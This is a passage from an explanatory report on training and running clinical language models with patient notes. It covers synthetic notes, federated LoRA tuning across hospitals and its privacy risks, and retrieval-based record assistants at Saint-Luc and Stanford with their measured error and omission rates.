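Sarkar and colleagues also set δ at 1 in 1,304, much looser than the 1 in 100,000 that researchers often use. They did not train another model on the notes, so the study cannot show whether the notes are useful. With the shorter prompts, Llama 3.1's notes contained only about a fifth of the requested key phrases word for word, though it may have paraphrased some of the others.

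### How errors reach the trained model

A synthetic note that contains a mistake can still teach a model to summarise faithfully if the summary matches the note. Suppose the generator reverses Keller's warfarin dates and then summarises the reversed note, saying that she has stopped the drug. Keller still takes it, but the summary matches the note, so the pair doesn't teach the model to hallucinate. If the hospital instead pairs the reversed note with Keller's real summary, which says she takes 3 mg a day, the model learns to contradict the note it is given.

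Synthetic pairs could have an advantage over doctors' summaries, which often include facts that the notes don't support. In Kweon and colleagues' method, a model avoids this by writing each answer from the note alone. But that model can hallucinate too, and some errors do harm even when the note and the summary agree. For example, a model trained on enough notes that call omeprazole an antibiotic may repeat the mistake to a doctor.

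Developers often use a second model to find errors in synthetic notes. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, warn that a checker with the same blind spots as the generator may miss the generator's mistakes. They also found that most studies they surveyed test the trained model on more synthetic text, which hides errors that the training and test notes share.

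Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026), of the health-data company Veradigm and the cloud company Snowflake, fine-tuned Llama 3 on synthetic notes in *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*. Their generator wrote the notes from randomly chosen diagnosis codes and descriptions of the structure and style of real documents. Fine-tuning raised the model's F1 score for exact diagnosis codes from 0.18 to 0.70. But the test notes came from the same generator, so the result does not show how well the model would code a real doctor's note.

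Rare conditions can disappear as well. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained a model on real notes, trained a fresh copy on its output, and repeated the process. In a set of 790 clinical notes, the number of different medical terms fell from 656 in the real text to 464 in the first synthetic set and 222 in the fourth. In a separate set of radiology reports, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the researchers' sample by the fourth round.

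A hospital that makes one set of synthetic notes and keeps using real ones would face a smaller loss. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of training on synthetic text need not make a general model worse, although models trained on textbook-style synthetic text showed signs of decline. The evidence on mixing real and synthetic data is less clear. Experiments by He and colleagues preserved variety by adding real data and filtering for quality, but *ASCRIBE* (2026), a study of software that writes Thai clinical notes, found that simply mixing the two gave inconsistent improvements.

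Developers can also use a generator to write extra notes about a rare condition, which they cannot do with real records. This works only if the generator can already describe the condition accurately, so it would not help with a drug interaction that appears only in the hospital's own notes.

Synthetic notes can also be too tidy. In *Can GPT-3.5 Generate and Code Discharge Summaries?* (Falis et al., 2024), clinicians compared GPT-3.5's summaries with real ones. They rated the synthetic summaries slightly higher for correctness but much lower for informativeness. For overall acceptability, the synthetic summaries averaged 2.2 and the real ones 4.6, though the clinicians often disagreed with each other. A model trained on such text gets little practice at finding the important fact in a long, repetitive record, or at noticing that a later allergy test contradicts an entry like Keller's. Term2Note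 may worsen this by keeping the most predictable version of each note.

None of these experiments counted hallucinations in summaries from two copies of a model, one trained on real notes and the other on synthetic ones. The closest is the evaluation of Asclepius, in which clinicians penalised any incorrect statement but combined errors and omissions in a single score.

### Are synthetic notes anonymous?

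Whether synthetic notes are anonymous, as people sometimes describe them, depends on their source. The description is reasonable for notes based on invented facts, which are not about real patients. Notes based on case reports are as anonymous as the reports, which do describe real people. The copying that Chuang and colleagues measured shows that notes made from hospital records are not always anonymous.

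Removing copied names and dates from synthetic notes would not fully protect patients' privacy. Wu, Schlegel and colleagues found that more than half of the MIMIC-IV notes they analysed contained a medical term that appeared in no other note. In sections such as the hospital course and medication, over 96% had a unique combination of terms. A rewrite that keeps all of a patient's clinical facts may therefore still single that patient out.

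Releasing synthetic notes instead of the generator prevents outsiders from prompting the generator with a patient's appointment details, which is how Ronaghi and colleagues extracted so much from their model. But *The Canary's Echo* (2025) showed that the synthetic text alone can reveal whether a particular record was in the generator's training data. It also found that the strange planted passages that work best for testing models work less well for testing synthetic text, because they have little influence on what the generator writes. More ordinary details may therefore still be exposed even if a hospital finds none of its planted passages in the output.

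Synthetic notes are still subject to the legal tests for de-identified or anonymous data, even though official bodies have encouraged the use of synthetic data. According to Sarkar and colleagues, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists synthetic data among the best practices for de-identifying government data sets. European regulators have suggested it as a way to use less personal data. The review *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research* finds no robust way to determine whether a synthetic data set is different enough from the original to be anonymous, and considers the legal status of synthetic data ambiguous under both HIPAA and the GDPR.

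Sarkar and colleagues conclude that their synthetic notes do not meet HIPAA's de-identification standard. That is fair under Safe Harbor, but under Expert Determination a hospital could filter the notes and try to show that the remaining risk was very small.

As with de-identification, a hospital needs a legal basis for using real records to make the notes, even if the result is anonymous.

### Dependence on one Boston hospital

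Much of this evidence comes from a single institution. Chuang and colleagues' study, the Term2Note study and the comparison of Asclepius with a model trained on real notes all used MIMIC, whose notes come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The i2b2 notes come from Partners HealthCare, another Boston hospital group. Researchers rely on these collections because few others are available to outsiders, and using the same data makes it easier to compare methods.

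Methods built on these notes may not work as well elsewhere. Term2Note finds the sections of a note by looking for headings common in MIMIC. When the researchers removed this step, a measure of similarity to real notes fell from 0.53 to 0.02 (1 is the best score). A hospital whose doctors use other headings, or none, would have to adapt the software. *Measuring the gap* cites several studies in which synthetic notes led to noticeably worse performance, though the Dutch de-identification tagger described earlier did slightly better with synthetic training text than with real notes.

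The leakage results may not carry over either. The MIMIC experiments used discharge summaries, which doctors usually write once per hospital stay. Daily progress notes would include more near-copies, so a generator trained on them might leak more.

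## Tuning one model across several hospitals

Federated tuning lets hospitals train a model on more notes than any one of them holds by sharing model updates instead of the notes. The updates can still reveal patients' notes, however. In experiments, the shared model usually performs nearly as well as one trained on pooled records. It helps hospitals with little training data most and adds little for those with plenty. Nearly all published results on clinical text come from simulations.

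### One round of training

Suppose Keller's hospital and two others want to tune a discharge summariser together. A coordinator, which might be one of the hospitals, a university or a company, runs a server that connects them. One round has four steps:

1. The coordinator sends every hospital the same model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own notes for a set number of steps.
3. Each hospital sends back its new weights, or the difference from the old ones.
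4. The coordinator averages what it receives, and the result becomes the starting model for the next round.

The standard method, federated averaging, gives each hospital influence in proportion to its data:

> w = Σ (nₖ ÷ n) wₖ

Here wₖ is the value that hospital k returns for a weight, nₖ is its number of training notes, n is the total across all hospitals, and w is the new shared value. Suppose the three hospitals have 60,000, 30,000 and 10,000 notes, with Keller's the smallest, and return 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 for one weight. The shared value is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.35, whereas a plain average would be 0.50. If doctors at the largest hospital rarely mention doses in their summaries, the shared model will tend to leave doses out everywhere.

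### Sending an adapter instead of the whole model

A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 30 gigabytes at full precision, and every hospital would have to receive and return it in each round. A LoRA adapter greatly reduces the amount of data transferred. The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and the hospital trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. In a rank-8 adapter, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so together they contain 65,536 weights, or 1/256 as many.

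In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used rank-16 adapters throughout Llama 3.1 and had to send 41.9 million weights instead of 8.03 billion. This cut total traffic for two sites over two rounds from 239 gigabytes to 1.25. Training needed about 14 gigabytes of memory, which a single consumer graphics card can provide.

Adapters complicate the averaging, because the model uses the product BA. Averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately gives a different result from averaging the products:

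> average of the products = ½ (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)
>
> product of the averages = ¼ (B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)

In a simple case, each matrix is a single number. One hospital has B = 1 and A = 1, and the other has B = −1 and A = −1. Both products are 1, so both hospitals made the same change to the model, and the average of the products is also 1. But the two Bs average to 0, as do the two As, so averaging B and A separately erases the change.

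To avoid this, the coordinator can multiply each hospital's matrices together before averaging, then compress the average back to the original rank. *Pub2FedIE* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods, each with two ways of weighting the sites, and found that average scores differed by at most 0.27 points on a 100-point scale. The sites all started from the same adapter and trained briefly, so their matrices were unlikely to diverge as sharply as those in the example.

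### Simulations with real notes

Li, Chen and colleagues tested their method, Fed-MedLoRA, on extracting facts from notes. The model had to find problems, drugs, tests and treatments, then link them to details such as doses, dates and negations. In Keller's note, it would have to link "warfarin" to "3 mg" and "bleeding" to "no further". Existing data sets stood in for the separate sites: MIMIC-III, the sample reports in MTSamples, and notes from UT Physicians in Texas.

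An improved version, Fed-MedLoRA+, also tests each site's adapter on a few notes held by the coordinator and gives more weight to adapters that do well. After training on all three data sets, it scored an F1 of 0.803 for finding terms in MIMIC-III, compared with 0.840 for a model trained on the pooled notes. On the other two, it came within about 0.01 of the pooled model. The researchers also labelled 291 sentences from four patients at Yale New Haven Health, which had contributed no training data. Fed-MedLoRA+ scored 0.730 on these sentences, compared with 0.733 for the pooled model and 0.397 for the original model, though four patients are too few to represent a hospital.

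The comparison with single-site training is less useful. Models trained on one data set averaged 0.775 on MIMIC-III, but that average includes models trained on the other data sets as well as the one trained on MIMIC-III. A hospital deciding whether to join needs to know how the shared model compares with one trained on its own notes.

Cao and colleagues made that comparison with the same three data sets, simulating all three sites on one graphics processor. After 30 training steps per site, the shared adapter beat the sites' own adapters by an average of 3.6 points with Qwen3.5 and 4.1 with Llama 3.1. After 120 steps, it averaged 0.2 points better with Qwen3.5 and 0.7 worse with Llama 3.1. The effect also varied widely between sites. In one test with Llama 3.1, sharing raised the MIMIC-III score by 11.0 points and lowered the UT Physicians score by 1.5.

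Training on public data first improved the local adapters more than averaging them across hospitals did. The researchers began by training the adapter on published biomedical text labelled by experts. After 30 further steps on local notes, the local adapters scored 13 to 14 points higher than they did without this first stage, about three times the gain from averaging. A hospital could add this stage without exposing any patient's record or signing an agreement with another hospital.

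Adding more sites does not always improve a model. When Li, Chen and colleagues divided the notes among ten simulated sites, the federated model scored 3.9 points lower than the model trained on pooled notes at finding terms and 7.5 points lower at linking them. *Federated Learning for ICD Classification with Lightweight Models and Pretrained Embeddings* (2025) used 20 simulated sites, but all the notes came from MIMIC-IV, which covers one Boston hospital, so the experiment did not test the effect of differences in note-writing between hospitals.

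### Three health systems with coded events

In August 2026, *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues) reported a larger test with records from three separate health systems. The test used coded events, such as laboratory results and transfers between wards, but no clinical notes. The team trained a model with 76.9 million weights on intensive-care stays, then used it to predict 12 outcomes after the first day, including death and the need for a ventilator. The table gives the average AUROC after one pass through the training data.

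| Health system | Hospital stays | Own data only | Federated averaging | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Chicago | 22,000 | 0.770 | 0.770 | 0.790 |
| Northwestern Medicine | 65,756 | 0.794 | 0.790 | 0.802 |
| Beth Israel Deaconess (MIMIC) | 34,495 | 0.798 | 0.784 | 0.808 |

Federated training came within 0.024 of pooled training but did not beat training at each health system alone. Pooling added only 0.008 to 0.020 over local training, so even perfect averaging would have helped little. The federated model was more useful when the researchers simulated a hospital with few records. A model trained at the other two health systems then generally did better than a local one, until the local hospital had about 3,000 training examples.

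Hospitals would not need to exchange weights often. Raising the number of rounds from one to five improved the average score from 0.767 to 0.779, and going from 10 rounds to 50 did not improve it further. The averaging method mattered more, since FedAdam, a more elaborate method, scored 0.13 to 0.17 below pooled training.

The records came from three institutions, but the researchers had permission to combine them, so the experiment tested the mathematics of federation and not the practical work of running it between hospitals. Results could also differ for notes, because experts had already converted the events in these records to a shared format, and free text has no equivalent.

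### What working networks have done

The Cancer AI Alliance connects four American cancer centres: Dana-Farber, Fred Hutch, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins. According to Dana-Farber, its first eight projects use structured, de-identified data covering more than a million patients. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Launch Projects Under the Cancer AI Alliance* (2025) describes one project in which researchers are fine-tuning a language model on structured record data to predict later diagnoses, treatments and test results.

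In March 2026, the projects were still pilots. Fred Hutch (2026) describes the plan for one of them, a model to identify patients who need early radiotherapy for cancer in their bones. Researchers design the model on Fred Hutch's data, then send it to the other centres. Each centre trains it on about 70% of its patients and later tests the combined version on the remaining 30%. The lead researcher hoped to have a model running within months.

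A US National Cancer Institute (NCI) network comes closer to federated tuning of a language model. NCI's *Federated Learning* says that the institute is funding four centres in 2026 to match patients with clinical trials by combining LoRA adapters for MedGemma, Google's medical model. NCI has not published results or said whether the training data includes notes. The institute's Early Detection Research Network describes another project, with the University of California, San Francisco, in which a language model analyses notes at each site and the sites jointly train a model to predict risk from the analysis.

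A Nordic-Baltic network set out to train language models on clinical text from five countries, to find medical implants and drug side effects. *Implementing a Nordic-Baltic Federated Health Data Network* (Chomutare, Babic and colleagues, 2024) reports a test across six physically separate sites. The F1 score was 0.96 or 0.97 whether two, four or six sites took part. As a precaution before using real records, the sites trained on public text with no patient data. The test therefore showed that the connections worked, but not whether the model could learn from notes in several languages.

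Hospitals can run real federations when the data is easier to standardise. In *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, eight German university hospitals trained a model on heart scans over 20 rounds. But only 5.2% of 612 studies of federated learning in health care involved real clinical applications, according to a review cited in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* (Peltonen and Chomutare, 2026).

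### What the updates and the shared model can reveal

Each hospital calculates its update from patients' notes, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct text from those notes using the update. In a gradient inversion attack, the attacker guesses some text, calculates the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the text until that gradient matches the one the hospital sent. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) reports recovering up to 92.9% of the training text this way. Larger batches are not a reliable defence, even though they mix more passages into each gradient. *SOMP* (2026) made its largest improvements over earlier attacks when batches were large and passages were long.

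*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) describes an attack in which a dishonest coordinator sends out a doctored model and adapter. When a hospital trains them, its text becomes embedded in the adapter's gradients, and the coordinator can calculate the text directly from those gradients. A hospital can make this attack harder by getting the base model from a source it trusts instead of from the coordinator.

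These attacks work on gradients. In Fed-MedLoRA, a site sends back an adapter only after training on all its notes, so the adapter combines many gradients. Recovering Keller's note from it would probably be harder, but the recovery rate in one setting is poor evidence about the rate in the other.

The finished model is a separate risk, because it may have memorised notes from any of the hospitals. Federated tuning also puts a copy in every participating hospital, so many more people can query it. Neither Li, Chen and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues tested whether their shared models reproduced training notes, though both acknowledge that federated training can leak information.

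### Secure aggregation and added noise

Secure aggregation lets the coordinator calculate the total without seeing any hospital's contribution. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. In the earlier example, the weighted contributions were 0.12, 0.15 and 0.08. Suppose the largest hospital shares the number 5 with the middle one and 2 with Keller's, and the middle hospital shares 7 with Keller's. They send:

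- largest: 0.12 + 5 + 2 = 7.12
- middle: 0.15 − 5 + 7 = 2.15
- Keller's: 0.08 − 2 − 7 = −8.92

Each number is meaningless alone, but they add up to 0.35, the correct shared value. Real systems do this for every weight, with far larger random numbers.

The method has drawbacks beyond the extra computing. If a hospital loses its connection partway through a round, its random numbers no longer cancel, so the others need a way to reconstruct them. Because the coordinator sees only sums, it cannot detect a faulty update or test each hospital's adapter separately, as Fed-MedLoRA+ requires. For the same reason, averaging the products of the adapter matrices would require each hospital to send the full 16.8-million-weight product, which eliminates LoRA's reduction in the amount of data sent. The hospitals could instead agree on one fixed A and train only B, and averaging B would then give exactly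 the same result as averaging the products.

*Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) proposes secure aggregation for adapters trained on clinics' ordinary computers, and Li, Chen and colleagues leave it for future work. Neither measures its overhead. Secure aggregation also leaves the total visible, so if only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own contribution and obtain the other's.

Adding noise also protects the total. Li, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the adapters before sending them. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 barely changed the scores, while 0.01 lowered F1 by about 5%. They did not measure the effect on an attacker's success or state a privacy budget, so the experiment does not show how much protection the noise provided.

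Each hospital could train with DP-SGD to get a formal differential privacy guarantee, but this lowers accuracy, as described earlier. Secure aggregation can reduce that loss. If four hospitals each add enough noise to protect their own patients without relying on the others, the total contains twice as much noise as it needs. If the coordinator can see only the total, each hospital can add half as much, provided that all four add their share. The guarantee should cover individual patients rather than whole hospitals, because hiding everything that one of only a few hospitals contributed would hide much of what the model was supposed to learn.

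### Permission, and control of the model

Training on Keller's note is a use of her data even if the note never leaves the building. Her hospital still needs a lawful purpose under HIPAA, or a lawful basis and a health data exception under the GDPR, as well as its own approvals. If the updates could reveal her note, sending them to the coordinator may also count as disclosing it. The Cancer AI Alliance uses de-identified data under protocols approved by review boards, even though the records stay at each centre. Chomutare and colleagues also say hospitals should de-identify text before loading it onto the computers that take part in training.

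In Europe, hospitals that decide together why and how to train a model are joint controllers. Members of the Nordic-Baltic network accepted this status, and each still had to get the permits its own country required. Peltonen and Chomutare, who worked on the network, write that Europe has no legal framework for training across countries and that national interpretations of the GDPR differ. They also found no satisfactory answer to who owns a model trained by six institutions in five countries.

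The hospitals need to agree on how to govern the shared model before training. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* recommends that they define who starts a training run, who approves updates and who responds to security or performance problems. They also need to decide who may keep or sell the weights, and what happens when a member leaves, since its notes have already influenced the model. If Keller succeeds in having her data erased and the hospitals choose to retrain, all of them have to take part. NCI's network has been working on membership and transaction agreements and is drafting bylaws.

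All this takes staff and money. Peltonen and Chomutare say that most of the budget for such a project should go to coordination, governance and helping specialists understand one another. Configuring the firewalls alone took weeks, and every site needed someone who understood the code it was running. They do not favour pooling the records instead, because they think it often makes the same problems worse. But smaller hospitals, which stand to gain most from a shared model, are the least likely to have the staff to join.

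### When hospitals write differently

Differences in how hospitals write notes could make a shared model more accurate. Doctors at one hospital may often put facts in their summaries that are missing from the notes, like Keller's stomach tablet. Averaging with hospitals where doctors don't do this should weaken the habit's effect on the model, unless the first hospital is by far the largest.

The differences could also lead the model to misinterpret notes. Some clinicians write "d/c" for "discharge" and others for "discontinue". A model given "warfarin 3 mg, d/c 14 March" might report that Keller went home on the drug that day or that she stopped taking it. Averaging the weights does not give the model information about which meaning applies at her hospital.

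The extraction studies suggest that training on more varied data can help or hurt. On notes from the i2b2 collection, which were not used in training, models tuned on one of three data sets averaged 0.756 at finding terms, while Fed-MedLoRA+ scored 0.852. That suggests variety helps a model cope with an unfamiliar hospital. But adding UT Physicians to the training data lowered Fed-MedLoRA+'s score on MIMIC-III from 0.850 to 0.803. The pooled model's score also fell, from 0.856 to 0.840, so federation caused only part of the drop. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that differences in content and inconsistent labelling lowered the scores.

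None of these studies counted hallucinations in summaries. The closest evidence is a review of 200 extraction errors made by Fed-MedLoRA, of which 36% were missed terms and 9% were terms the model should not have extracted. The researchers did not review errors from models trained at one site in the same way, so it is unclear whether training across sites changed these proportions. Hospitals that tune a summariser together would need to count hallucinations and omissions separately at each site, and compare the shared model with a locally tuned one and a well-prompted general one. A hospital where the shared model does worse could tune it further on its own notes, or leave the federation and keep its own adapter.

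## Reading the record at run time instead of training on it

A hospital can use patient notes without training a model on them by putting parts of a patient's record into the prompt when a clinician asks about that patient. Hospitals in Brussels and at Stanford already run such systems for more than a thousand staff each. In recent tests, models used this way rarely invented facts but often left out important ones. The prompts and logs also contain patient information that the hospital has to protect.

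### From question to answer

Suppose Keller's doctor asks what dose of warfarin she takes. A typical system works in six steps:

1. Check access. The assistant opens inside the health record and uses the doctor's own permissions, so it can read only what the doctor may read.
2. Search. Keyword search looks for notes containing "warfarin". Dense retrieval converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then picks the closest passages, so it can also find "blood thinner".
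3. Build the prompt. The software adds the passages and their dates to the question, and tells the model to answer only from them.
4. Answer. The model writes a reply, and the software lists or links the notes it used.
5. Review. The doctor opens the links and checks the reply.
6. Keep or delete the log, which may contain the question, the passages and the reply.

Some systems skip the search and put the whole record into the prompt.

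Here the search finds the note of 12 March, and the model answers 3 mg. If the doctor changes the dose tomorrow, the next answer can use the new note without retraining. Access rules also still apply, so a ward clerk who cannot open Keller's record cannot get her notes through the assistant.

The old penicillin allergy is harder to handle because thirty copied notes mention it and one letter from the allergy clinic corrects it. The search may return several copies and miss the letter. Checking the dates does not solve this, because each copy has the date of the note it was pasted into.

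The system can also miss the bleed. Suppose the doctor asks whether Keller can take ibuprofen, which can cause stomach bleeding, for a sore knee. The search may return only notes about her knee, or it may find the 12 March note but the model may leave the bleed out of its answer. Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor*, distinguish these two causes of omission. They point out that a doctor can check a false statement by following its link, which isn't possible when the statement is missing. The doctor could find the omission by reading the whole record, but that would cancel the time saved. All eight clinicians in an ongoing interview study raised concerns about hallucination, but none had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer asked.

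### The Saint-Luc pilot in Brussels

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital, built an assistant into its Epic health record. It uses Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, which a hospital can download and run itself. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe a one-month pilot with 28 senior physicians from nine specialties, including oncology, geriatrics and emergency medicine.

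Every prompt includes the patient's age, sex, allergies, long-term conditions, medicines and immunisations, with the date staff recorded each clinical item. The software then adds as many as 20 hospital documents, stopping at 50,000 characters, or roughly 8,000 words. The full system can also search medical literature and fetch the ten most recent letters and reports from Brussels' regional health network, but the physicians had these functions only in the last week.

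Eighteen of the 28 physicians (64%) used the assistant daily, and five stopped after trying it. The physicians held 482 conversations with it. About 30% began with a request for a summary, 29% with a search for particular information, 25% with a question about possible diagnoses and 15% with a request to draft part of a note.

The pilot did not measure accuracy. The physicians rated only 47 of 815 answers, 25 positively and 22 negatively. When they gave a reason for a negative rating, they cited omission six times, misunderstanding three times, factual error twice and hallucination once. The hallucination was a statement that the patient's doctors were considering palliative care. The record did not mention this, but the physician said it was true. One omission happened because the software had not indexed pathology results correctly.

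Some of the reported mistakes would matter to a patient like Keller. One physician wrote that the assistant seemed to confuse preventive doses of blood thinners with treatment doses, and did not put events in the right order. When another asked it to calculate a bleeding-risk score, it found the right data but misinterpreted parts of the score. Answers that physicians rated positively could also contain errors. One physician approved an answer while commenting that it misreported which eye muscles a surgeon had operated on.

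To comply with the GDPR, the hospital consulted its data protection officer and completed an impact assessment before launch. It kept patient data inside its network. When a physician opens the assistant, Epic issues an access token limited to the selected patient and to the data the physician's role allows them to see, and the hospital can audit each access. The hospital also notified the Belgian medicines agency that the assistant was an in-house medical device. Griot and colleagues write that the system stores nothing permanently outside the session. But the interface shows past conversations, and the researchers later sorted conversations by their titles and first messages, so the hospital must have kept some of the text.

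After the pilot, Saint-Luc opened the assistant to the whole hospital. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 physicians, nurses and students held 14,910 conversations. They rated fewer than 1% of the answers, 90 positively and 100 negatively. The pilot and rollout show that clinicians will use such a system, but neither gives a reliable error rate.

### Stanford's ChatEHR

Stanford Health Care has published an error rate for its own assistant, ChatEHR. Users choose a time range and types of data, and the software puts all matching data into the prompt, up to the entire record. If the text is too long for the model, the software splits it, processes the parts in parallel and combines the results. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,075 users and 23,000 sessions in the three months after the September 2025 launch. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*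 page lists more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions by July 2026.

The researchers checked the 719 summaries in a 10% sample of conversations, using an adapted version of VeriFact, the claim checker described earlier, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The summaries averaged 0.73 claims with no basis in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. Shah and colleagues call only the first kind hallucinations, but both fit the broader definition used here. Half of the summaries had no more than one unsupported claim.

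These figures depend on the checker, which may count a true claim as a hallucination if its search misses the supporting passage. Shah and colleagues do not report how often clinicians agreed with Gemini's verdicts, and they did not count omissions. When people reviewed errors from an earlier pilot, they mostly found mistakes in the order of events, in numbers, and in who had done what. Some summaries also got the purpose of care wrong, such as by describing tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem. At the time of the report, ChatEHR did not yet link each fact to its place in the record. Such links would make these mistakes easier to catch.

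Results also varied by task. In an early trial at an ear, nose and throat clinic, two-thirds of the summaries were usable, compared with only one-eighth of the drafts summarising a nurse's shift.

### Aarau and UCSF

The Cantonal Hospital Aarau in Switzerland also kept its models on site, but it trained one on patient data. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mixtral 8×7B on 4,442 pseudonymised cases of planned chemotherapy, acute heart disease or back pain. They also tested models without fine-tuning, giving each the same facts about the patient. Nine physicians scored 150 generated notes from 9 to 45 without knowing which method had produced each note.

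Physicians gave the fine-tuned model a median score of 33. The same model without fine-tuning scored 32 when its prompt included four sample discharge notes and 28 when it did not. Burn and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning substantially improves performance. Automatic measures of word overlap support this, but they mainly measure how closely the text resembles what doctors wrote. The physicians' ratings suggest that the four sample notes provided most of the benefit. The study cannot show which method was safer, because the physicians often disagreed with each other and rated hallucination on a five-point scale instead of counting false statements.

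The sample notes came from real patients, so each prompt contained information about people other than the one receiving care. Pseudonymising the notes reduced the privacy risk, and a hospital could avoid it by writing fictional examples instead.

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) protects patients by limiting what the model receives. Its research tool, MedCP, answers questions about groups of patients, such as how many had low potassium within 30 days of starting a certain kind of drug. In *An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records*, Bellucci, Gu and colleagues (2026) used two outside models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to write the database queries. Software runs each query inside UCSF's network on records the university has already de-identified under Safe Harbor. It blocks any query that would change the database and returns only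 de-identified or aggregate results to the model. No free-text notes go to outside services. The exchange with the models passes through Versa, a UCSF gateway covered by a business associate agreement.

Two experts scored the answers to 100 questions on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.5 averaged 1.27 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 1.02 when they had access to both the records and a database of biomedical knowledge. One common problem was that the queries handled time incorrectly. A researcher could use MedCP to study bleeding among people who take warfarin, but Keller's doctor could not use it to find out what dose she takes. A hospital cannot use the same arrangement at the bedside, because care there requires giving the model details about an identified patient.

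### How often these systems make mistakes

Several studies from 2026 measured errors in answers or summaries based on a patient's record.

*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 508 questions about 68 Stanford patients. For each question, a language model listed the facts a good answer should contain, and physicians checked the list. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) put the whole records of 183 breast-clinic patients into the prompts of open-weight models. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) tested summaries of artificial records. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes software that ranks facts that may be missing from a summary. Two clinicians reviewed the software's top ten suggestions for each of 25 AI-written summaries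 of hospital stays.

| Study | False or unsupported statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 2.33 per summary | Not counted |
| Cahoon and colleagues | 0.8% of the facts stated, in a sample of 50 questions | 22% of expected facts, best model |
| *Synthetic Hospital* | Near zero | 45% to 62% of relevant findings, best prompting method |
| *OmitEHR* | Not counted | At least one in 24 of 25 summaries |
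| Saukkoriipi and colleagues | 2.9% of answers had a clinically significant error, best model | Not counted separately |

The first two rows do not necessarily conflict. A long summary may contain dozens of claims, so two errors could be a small share of them. The Stanford assistant also handled whatever its users asked, while the benchmark used prepared questions.

The omission rates are much higher than the 3.45% that Asgari and colleagues found in notes of mock consultations. Each of those notes covered one short conversation, whereas a summary may have to cover years of records. Omission is also partly a matter of opinion. Cahoon and colleagues found that comparing answers with a single reference answer made the models look worse than they were, because clinicians can reasonably choose different facts. In the *OmitEHR* test, both clinicians judged 71 of the 250 suggestions to be meaningful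 omissions, and at least one clinician judged 141 to be. But they reviewed only ten suggestions per summary, so they may have missed other omissions.

Physicians who use these tools report a similar pattern. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 comments from ten physicians, who reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. But a single false word can be serious. One summary changed the description of a patient's heart valve narrowing from "moderate" to "severe".

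*OmitEHR* partly addresses the problem that Roberts and colleagues describe. A doctor could check ten suggested omissions much faster than they could read the full record. Keller's doctor would then have a good chance of seeing the bleed if the software ranked it highly.

Sending more of the record does not always help. In Cahoon and colleagues' tests, dense retrieval found at least as many of the expected facts as filling the prompt with recent notes, while using 69% less text on average. A hospital can therefore send the model less of a patient's history without necessarily causing more omissions. Letting the model run its own series of searches did not improve on dense retrieval. In *EHR-MCP*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4.1 consistently chose the right search tools for six infection-control tasks at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo, but they tested it on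 only eight patients.

The Finnish result is encouraging for smaller hospitals, since the best model answered 95.3% of questions correctly and ran offline. Models adapted to medicine or to Finnish had no consistent advantage over general ones. However, the longest records contained about 27,000 tokens, far fewer than many of the Stanford records. In 0.96% of responses, rewording the question made the difference between a correct answer and a clinically significant error.

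### What retrieval cannot correct

Even if the search finds every relevant note, the model can still recommend the wrong dose. Suppose Keller's doctor asks whether Keller should go back to 5 mg of warfarin. The answer depends on weighing a possible stroke against another bleed, and that judgment isn't written anywhere in her record. In the NHS medication study, the model had the patient's coded record, yet many failures came from overconfidence or from applying guidelines without regard to the patient.

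Such errors can be hard to notice. In Brussels, the physician agreed with the assistant's conclusion that the patient needed a blood thinner and close monitoring, but found mistakes in the details of the bleeding-risk score that a doctor who checked only the conclusion would have missed.

Retrieval can supply medical facts as well as patient notes. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* tested a model on 213 prescriptions with and without added drug information. With that information, the share with a hallucination fell from 19.7% to 4.7%. Most of the remaining errors concerned drug interactions, usually in prescriptions for more than two drugs. Reliable drug information would help a model answer the question about ibuprofen, but it would not determine how much risk Keller should accept.

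In ChatEHR, the model is instructed to use only the patient's notes and not to fill gaps with general medical knowledge. This should make it less likely to invent facts, but it also makes the assistant less suitable for advice about treatment. The assistant still cannot recover anything that clinicians never wrote down.

### On-site or contracted models

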